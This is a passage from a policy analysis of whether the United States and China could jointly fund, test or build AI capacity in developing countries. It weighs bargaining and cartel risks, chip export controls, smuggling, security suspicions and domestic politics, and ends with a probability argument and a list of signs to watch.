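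The host country also needs somebody who understands the test results. Regulators in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand have run AI sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision for a limited time. A study of these sandboxes found that they were most useful for teaching the regulators, but that where officials stayed passive, companies could end up shaping the rules. If American and Chinese engineers did all the testing, officials in the host country would probably learn little too.

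### Whether shared work keeps the two sides talking

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, points to collaboration between American and Soviet laboratories on securing nuclear material and making reactors safer. This precedent is less comforting than it sounds, because the main laboratory programme for securing nuclear material began in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and while Russia badly needed the money. Russia ended most of the cooperation 20 years later, when relations broke down over Ukraine. To their credit, the scientists had kept working together through several earlier disputes, but their work didn't prevent the break over Ukraine.

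The American and Chinese aid projects of 2012 to 2017 didn't prevent the trade war, and the headquarters of Africa's disease control agency became the subject of a separate dispute. A joint data centre could also create new tension between the two governments if they argued over who had access to the servers.

A smaller benefit seems more likely, which is regular contact between specialists from both countries. A shared test would require it, and the 2026 dialogue has had almost no technical participants. Fudan University sees the value of the Trump–Xi talks for AI in "sustaining dialogue" and a shared understanding of bottom lines, with no immediate breakthrough. If that is the aim, a modest annual training course may do more good than a prestigious building. The fourth premise is the weakest of the four for large projects but reasonable for small ones.

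### What a host loses when its suppliers team up

Suppose a host country values a computing centre at $100 million. An American group could build it for $60 million and a Chinese company for $65 million. If they compete, the American group wins by bidding just under $65 million, and the host country gains about $35 million.

Now suppose the two make a joint bid, and working together cuts the cost to $55 million. The total gain rises to $45 million, but the host has no other bidder. If the host and the joint bidders split the gain evenly, the host pays $77.5 million and gains only $22.5 million.

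A third possibility is that the two still compete but build to common interfaces, which saves each of them $3 million.

| Arrangement | Cost to the builder | Price the host pays | Host's gain | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival bids | $60 million | $65 million | $35 million | $5 million |
| One joint bid | $55 million | $77.5 million | $22.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Two rival bids, common interfaces | $57 million | $62 million | $38 million | $5 million |

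For the joint bid to leave the host as well off as two rival bids, cooperation would have to cut the cost to $30 million, half of what the cheaper builder needed alone. A good fallback helps the host more than efficiency does. If the host could gain $20 million by renting computing power elsewhere, it and the joint bidders would split the remaining $25 million evenly, and the host would end up with $32.5 million.

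*The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* recommends this use of rivalry, which it calls "deliberate hedging". As an example of the rivalry, the Washington Examiner notes that an American answer to China's new AI organisation began to appear in less than seven weeks. But that answer was a G20 ministers' statement that China also joined, so it is weak evidence that competition produces funding.

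The objection also assumes two real bids, but for chips there is often only one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so a host country's threat to buy Chinese chips isn't very convincing. The host has more bargaining power when it buys cloud services, construction or adapted models.

Suppliers can also play host countries against each other. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheaper electricity. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the country. Nigeria would have been in a stronger position if its neighbours had enforced the same rules, whatever Washington and Beijing were doing. The bargaining objection is still serious, especially for any joint framework that merges the US and Chinese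 offers.

### A cartel of two

American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to Oxford University data in the NZ Herald. If their governments agreed on who could buy what, a host country that disliked the terms would have few other suppliers. The host would pay more even if the agreement didn't mention prices but reserved data centres for one side and farming projects for the other, or had the two governments tell each other about bids in advance.

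Developing countries have some reason to expect this. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the G7 countries discussed "trusted partner" access to AI without consulting them. Fudan University (2026) also concludes that developing countries differ too much in capability, dependence and regulatory preference to become an organised third pole alongside the US and China soon. A Chinese university may not be a neutral judge of that, but India and a Pacific island state clearly want different things from an AI supplier.

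Common terms may benefit people in the host country. If the United States and China both refused to sell face-recognition systems to police forces that no court supervises, some governments would call that a cartel, but many of the people being watched would welcome it.

Competition authorities usually let rival companies agree on technical standards but forbid them to fix prices or divide up customers. The United States and China could adopt the same rule in a joint framework, publish everything they agree on, and give host countries a vote on the standards. The vote matters because a standard can also shut people out. According to the World Bank, only a third of the members of the main international standards committee for AI come from developing countries.

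### Misuse, and safety as an excuse

Building AI capability in third countries would increase the number of people who could use it to do harm. According to the United Nations, its scientific panel warned in July 2026 that current safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. Some danger therefore exists already, and the risk of a joint framework should be judged by how much it would add.

A joint framework probably wouldn't help terrorists and criminals much, because they can already download open-weight models and don't need a public computing centre. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. A national centre with 1,000 H100-equivalent chips would add about 0.006 percent to that, and a hundred such centres would add about 0.6 percent. The risk from training people is harder to assess, because the same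 course that teaches someone to adapt a model for farmers also helps them remove its safeguards.

Chips can also leave the host country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. This would make a joint framework awkward, because Washington would want inspections of the host's data centre largely to keep the chips from China, its partner in the project.

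Host governments are the most likely to misuse the AI capability they receive. The World Bank warns that AI helps states watch their citizens and spread propaganda where institutions are too weak to restrain them. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* mentions reports of AI-generated content distorting public opinion in Burkina Faso, South Africa, Rwanda and the Congo. A government that wants such tools can get them without a joint framework, so refusing to create one wouldn't protect anyone. But the framework shouldn't make surveillance cheaper, which is a reason to fund crop advice and language data before general-purpose computing power.

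The opposite worry is that rich countries will use safety conditions to hold others back, an argument China already makes to developing countries. This worry is reasonable whenever a country that sells AI also writes the tests for its customers and future competitors. A fair condition would apply equally to the supplier's customers at home, and the host country would be able to afford it. In financial technology, running a regulatory sandbox has cost between $25,000 and more than $1 million. A framework that requires that kind of supervision from a poor country without paying for it is effectively a ban.

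The World Bank reports that in a survey KPMG and the University of Melbourne conducted in late 2024 and early 2025, most people in every economy except India agreed that AI needs regulation. People in emerging economies held this view even though more of them trusted AI (57 percent, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies). A government that dismisses every safety rule as foreign interference may therefore not represent its public's views.

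### What third countries say they want

The African Union's AI strategy calls for an "Africa-centric, development-oriented and inclusive approach" and, as quoted by CSIS, aims to "position Africa as a leader in inclusive and responsible AI development". In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed a declaration in Kigali, calling for safeguards to protect dignity, rights and the environment. Seventeen Latin American and Caribbean countries had made a similar commitment in Cartagena in August 2024.

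Vota recounts that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, asked why a country of 200 million people couldn't create its own AI instead of relying on China, the United States, South Korea or Japan. ASEAN's parallel statements with Washington and Beijing suggest that Southeast Asian governments mainly want to keep both partners. Bangladesh has looked to Europe for rules, signaling in its national AI strategy that it intends to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention.

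Sharma and Munga find two recurring priorities in national AI strategies across the developing world. One is economic development, mostly through practical uses in farming, health, education and public services. The other is economic security, which they describe as "domestic ownership of AI inputs", more local skill and less dependence on foreign providers. Some countries are pursuing both goals with their neighbours. South Africa's public supercomputing centre serves researchers across southern Africa, and a small South African model, InkubaLM, handles Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu without a large data centre.

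CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that most countries at the UN have called for cooperation to narrow the digital divide, and that only the United States pushed back. In these statements, countries ask for help and for a say in the rules, but not for a single offer from the United States and China. A government that wants to own its systems and keep several partners could easily accept a common safety test or compatible equipment, but it has good reason to distrust a framework that turns two suppliers into one.

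### The version that survives best

The objections are weakest against coordination, in which each power keeps its own programme and budget. The host still has two suppliers, and compatible interfaces make it easier to switch between them. A common test also keeps either supplier from winning a contract by skipping safety work. To avoid becoming a cartel, the two powers would have to not discuss prices, territories or pending bids. Host countries would also need a say in the test, or it could become another barrier.

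Coordination does little for a country that neither supplier is interested in. A small island state may get no bids, so it has no bargaining power to lose, and a pooled fund would probably serve it better. Large joint projects are the worst option, because they remove the host's second bidder and give it two foreign governments to satisfy. Most of these objections would not apply to a small flood-warning service that nobody was competing to build.

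## Why a joint framework is considered unlikely

Analysts rarely discuss the odds of a third-country framework directly, and most published pessimism is about the dialogue itself. Before the September talks, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia expected them to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology, according to Asia Times. His prediction was nearly right, and if the two governments can agree on so little about dangers they both face, sceptics can reasonably doubt that they will share customers, chips and money.

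The obstacles affect coordination, pooling and joint projects to different degrees. For example, an obstacle that rules out a shared data centre may not affect a shared safety test.

### Two sellers in the same markets

Host countries tend to return to their first supplier and write technical rules around what they have already bought, so each government loses future sales if it helps the other enter a market. Each will therefore give heavy weight to its rival's gains in the relative-gains formula.

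Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Few of the countries a joint framework would help are worth that much to a supplier, but the United States and China are also competing for members for their AI initiatives. Quartz (2026) describes the new AI organisation in Shanghai as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 35 member countries.

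Quartz reported in July that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable ones. If both went ahead, it would be harder to run Chinese models on American chips, currently the cheapest way to combine the two countries' technology. American cloud companies might have to stop offering Chinese models, and host countries might not be able to download the next generation.

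Commercial rivals agree on standards when incompatible equipment would shrink the market for all of them. Huawei and the American chip company Qualcomm have both helped write the standards for 5G mobile networks. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department relaxed its restrictions on Huawei so that American companies could work in the same standards bodies, because they were losing influence by staying away.

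The United States and China can coordinate on interfaces or tests despite their rivalry. But the rivalry makes it hard to pool money once the fund has to buy equipment from one side, and it probably rules out joint projects in any market valuable enough for the two countries to compete over.

### What a mixed data centre would need in law

American export law applies to advanced chips even after they leave the United States. A company in Kenya that passes such a chip to another company, or puts it to a new use, may need permission from the US government. The law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly all advanced chips made outside China.

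The November 2026 rule extended these controls from owning chips to renting them. It sets the limit for Chinese customers at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s.

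Suppose the public computing centre in the earlier example has 1,000 H100s. The table shows what would happen if Chinese companies took part in different ways.

| Feature of the centre | Legal consequence |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies use up to about 760 of the chips | No licence needed under the new data-centre control |
| Chinese companies use more than that | Licence needed; American officials decide case by case |
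| The centre is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence needed for the chips even without Chinese users, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company |
| The centre shares its workload with another as a single system | Chinese companies' use of both counts towards one limit |
| A Chinese company becomes a large customer later | The owner or operator needs a licence at that point |
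| The American chips sit inside foreign-made servers | The control still applies, however small the American share of the server's value |

The rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from building the centre, or the host's ministries from running a Chinese open-weight model for their own citizens. Chinese instructors could use half the chips for training courses without reaching the limit. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese shopping site could use the whole centre to recommend products. A Chinese company adapting a medical model on the same chips would need a licence.

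The fifth row matters most for a lasting framework, because the host's operating company would have to keep checking who owns its customers, directly or indirectly, for as long as it used the chips. The linked-centre provision also complicates the 2024 proposal by Sun and Sun that the United States and China share computing power with developing countries over a network.

Adding Huawei's Ascend chips would create a separate legal problem. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using them could violate American export law even outside the United States, because Huawei had probably produced them with American technology and without a licence. Days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend units, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. A host that installed both American and Huawei chips would want written assurance from Washington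 before using the Huawei ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it will consider import restrictions, new chip licences and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. One careless data-centre operator could therefore put a small country's clothing or coffee exports at risk.

Malaysia's government has reacted cautiously. It was already considering a law to monitor how data centres use advanced chips four days before Washington issued the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Afterwards its trade minister told operators to comply. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand may now be at risk, in a country that attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud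 investment in the first nine months of the year. Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Neither government wants to lose its supply of American chips, and most poorer countries would be even less able to resist.

But the law is less of a barrier than this suggests. The November rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which, as Okolo notes, would have set quotas on advanced chips for most developing countries. Washington never enforced that rule, but its repeal removes the threat of a worldwide licensing system. The US government would also be a party to any joint framework, so it could license the projects it had agreed to. Since the United States can remove the obstacle of export controls,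 its willingness to do so is important.

### What the chip disputes of 2026 suggest about Washington's intentions

Washington issued the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in China's cooperation with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

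Both complaints are about third countries. Washington regards a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers as a gap in its controls, while Beijing regards it as ordinary trade. A joint framework would require both governments to accept some version of that data centre. But the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days later and both leaders were friendly, so new chip restrictions don't automatically end other cooperation.

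The dispute over the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, is harder to interpret. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China. The chips passed through the United States first so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

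Officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but records released by a House committee mark them all "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July, and officials in Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the sales, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

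Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in a single quarter. Assuming a rough price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 9 percent of the number approved by May. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, which raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

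US chip sales to China are mixed evidence. An administration willing to approve 879,000 chips for China could presumably approve 1,000 for a public computing centre in Africa that Chinese engineers helped to run. But the sales stopped less than a year after Trump allowed them, although they were profitable for Nvidia and brought the US government revenue. A computing centre needs a dependable supply of parts and updates for at least five years.

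Inquiries into chip smuggling make officials more inclined to refuse a joint framework. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police the next month. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia.

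In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. After such cases, an official who licenses chips for a site with Chinese staff takes a personal risk. Congress will want to know who signed the licence if the chips disappear, but few people will complain if the official refuses the licence and a clinic goes without computers.

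A publicly owned centre could be easier to monitor than a private one. The host could publish a list of users, keep usage logs and let inspectors count the chips. These measures might persuade a cautious official, but only if Beijing accepted American inspections of a project it was helping to pay for.

Export controls don't prevent the two countries from coordinating, because American chips and Chinese training can be kept separate. A pooled fund could work if it bought chips from one supplier and limited Chinese companies' use of them. A joint project would depend on an export licence that Washington could later refuse to renew, and that uncertainty may deter investors even if officials approve the first shipment.

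### Equipment that neither side trusts

Whoever builds or maintains a data centre can install hidden access that lets them copy its data or shut it down. Inspectors can rarely prove that no such access exists, so suspicion remains even when they find nothing.

American officials often point to the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's servers had copied data to Shanghai every night for five years. Chinese and African Union officials denied it. Whether or not the report was accurate, American officials would fear similar copying of data from a joint computing centre.

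Chinese officials have similar worries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door, which the company denied. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. American senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent smuggling. Tracking would make it easier to license chips for a mixed site, but it would also confirm Beijing's suspicion that American hardware sends back information about its users.

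Ten years of independent inspection in Britain did not settle whether Huawei's telecommunications equipment was safe. From 2010, well-funded experts examined the equipment at a dedicated centre that Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw. They found serious engineering flaws but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. By 2019 they could offer only limited assurance that the equipment was safe. In 2020 Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks after new American chip sanctions made the company's future products harder to assess. A developing country would have fewer experts to carry out such inspections.

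Security concerns are a strong argument against shared hardware, at least where it would hold government or health records. They matter less for pooling if each centre has a single supplier and the host controls it. They hardly affect a shared safety test, because each side can read the questions and run them on its own machines.

### Politics in Washington

A pooled fund would need Congress to provide money for a project that also benefits China's reputation. This would be difficult at any time, and it is harder now that the administration has closed USAID and prefers exports to aid. Disputes with host countries can also be an obstacle. Okolo notes that the administration disinvited South Africa from this year's G20 summit, although the country has one of Africa's main public supercomputing centres.

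Congress has also passed laws that directly restrict work with China. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. A 2018 law stops federal agencies from using grants or loans to buy Huawei's telecommunications equipment, with limited exceptions. An American grant therefore couldn't normally pay for a computing centre's Huawei network, even if the host had chosen it for its price.

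Joint ventures face another set of rules. Treasury regulations that took effect in January 2025 banned Americans from entering joint ventures with Chinese partners anywhere in the world if they knew the venture would develop a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations. They had to notify the Treasury if the model would use more than 10²³. Congress wrote the programme into law that December. At the speed assumed earlier, the 1,000-chip centre would reach the notification threshold in about three days and the ban threshold in most of a year.

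Congress may add more restrictions. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. Bills that don't become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The Republicans' losses in the November midterms don't clearly make cooperation more likely, because Democrats have also criticised chip sales to China.

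American politics has still allowed narrow cooperation. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. A common test for medical chatbots would probably fall outside that agreement, but the officials and researchers writing the test wouldn't need new money from Congress. At least under this administration, politics in Washington makes a pooled fund almost impossible and joint projects very difficult. Coordination remains possible if the administration doesn't call it global governance. The wording would matter because Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance.

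### Politics in Beijing

China describes its dialogue with the United States in terms of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Beijing Review. In a joint framework, equal treatment would mean that American officials could not decide alone which projects went ahead. But as long as the projects used American chips, those officials would have a veto that their Chinese counterparts lacked.

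China could demand matching authority, such as approval of how the centre used Chinese models. This approval would be largely symbolic for open-weight models, which anyone can download. China's power supplies and construction companies give it more practical influence, though a host country could replace either more easily than it could replace Nvidia.

A private arrangement with Washington would also be awkward for China's standing among developing countries. Chinese officials have told those countries for years that they should all have an equal say, and might not want to appear to be making decisions with the United States alone.

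Beijing still wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and Washington doesn't want the UN to govern AI, so a pooled fund under a UN body would satisfy only Beijing. There is some room for compromise, since each government backed the other's resolution in 2024. The two could also publish matching statements without creating a new institution, as they did in September. That would work for coordination, such as on a test that a UN technical agency hosted but didn't enforce.

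### A dialogue about other things

Neither government has published an agenda item on third countries. The dialogue's American lead also handles the trade relationship. BIS states that his department, the Treasury, wrote and directed the November rule with the National Security Council. China's most recent complaint was about this rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen BIS issue a rule written by someone else.

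Chinese officials can raise chips whenever they meet Bessent, which could make the talks more fragile. His role could also help, because he has the standing to trade a clearer licensing procedure for Chinese help with inspections, and the Treasury already represents the United States in the World Bank and the regional development banks. If either government proposed a pooled fund, he would be one of the few American officials responsible for both sides of it.

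Quartz reports that China wanted technical rather than political talks when the two sides were planning the dialogue in July. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to deal with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Officials still working on definitions are unlikely to take up projects in Kenya soon. The absence of such projects from the agenda is mainly evidence that neither leader has asked for a joint framework, and it delays all three versions of the framework without blocking any of them, because they could be added quickly.

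### From "there are obstacles" to "it is unlikely"

To argue that a joint framework is unlikely, a sceptic has to show that it depends on several conditions, each of which could easily fail. Listing obstacles is not enough. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on smallpox, though they had more reasons not to than Washington and Beijing have on crop advice.

Suppose the outcome in question is that, by the end of 2030, both governments have published common terms for supporting AI in third countries and at least one project has started under them. Four steps might be necessary:

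1. Both governments put third countries on the agenda.
2. They agree on written terms.
3. Officials in both countries grant the permissions and money the terms require.
4. At least one host country signs.

If each of the four steps had a 60 percent chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the steps were independent, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. The framework would probably fail even though each step would probably succeed. This is the best argument for pessimism, and people often miss it when they judge a plan by its most visible obstacle.

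However, the steps affect each other. Suppose relations have a 50 percent chance of being good, in which case each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a 50 percent chance of being bad, in which case each succeeds 30 percent of the time. Each step still has a 60 percent chance on average, but the chance that all four succeed is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.3⁴, or about 33 percent. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 60 percent.

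Links between the steps can also lower the combined chance below 13 percent. For example, a friendly announcement by Trump and Xi might provoke Congress into banning the projects, or make host countries fear a cartel. If each of the four steps has a 60 percent chance and we don't know how they are linked, the combined chance could be anything from zero to 60 percent.

The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Splitting the same process into eight steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, would give an overall chance of under 2 percent. Each step should be able to fail separately, and its odds should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. By the third step, for example, both leaders would already have approved the terms, so the chance of a licence should be higher than it looks today.

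Different versions of the framework also need different steps. A shared test needs no chip licences, and existing budgets could pay for it. If it needed only two steps, each with a 60 percent chance, its overall chance would be 36 percent. A joint data centre needs all four steps and a company willing to supply chips for years, and several of those chances look well below 60 percent on the evidence of 2026. "Unlikely" is a fair description of the data centre and of a pooled fund with American public money. For a shared test or training course, the main reason for pessimism is that neither government has shown any interest so far, and that could change quickly.

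### Signs to watch

Licences, money and staff deserve more weight than statements, because a government that provides them gives something up. The dates below are current as of 5 December 2026.

| What to watch | When | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi at the G20 in Miami | 14–15 December 2026 | A written outcome that mentions AI in other countries | Neither government's account mentions the AI dialogue |
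| The trade truce | Expires 10 January 2027 | An extension | Expiry, or Chinese countermeasures over chips |
| Public comments on the chip rule | Close 19 January 2027 | A revision that makes licences easier for public computing centres | A lower limit or more named countries |
| Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit | Need licences by 17 February 2027 | Approvals with clear conditions | General refusals, or penalties against a host country |
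| The UN Global Dialogue in New York | May 2027 | Both powers support the same practical programme | Another divided vote on the UN's role |
| Chip and aid legislation in Congress | From January 2027 | An exemption for public-interest projects | A ban on federal support for projects with Chinese partners |
| Access to Chinese open-weight models | No date | Both governments leave it open | American limits on use or Chinese limits on downloads |
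| Delegations to the AI dialogue | Next session | Officials who handle development or model testing | Trade officials only |

A third country could produce a better sign than any of these by asking both governments to support the same small project, such as a collection of Swahili conversations about farming. The project would need no advanced chips and little money, so neither government could easily blame a refusal on export law or the budget.
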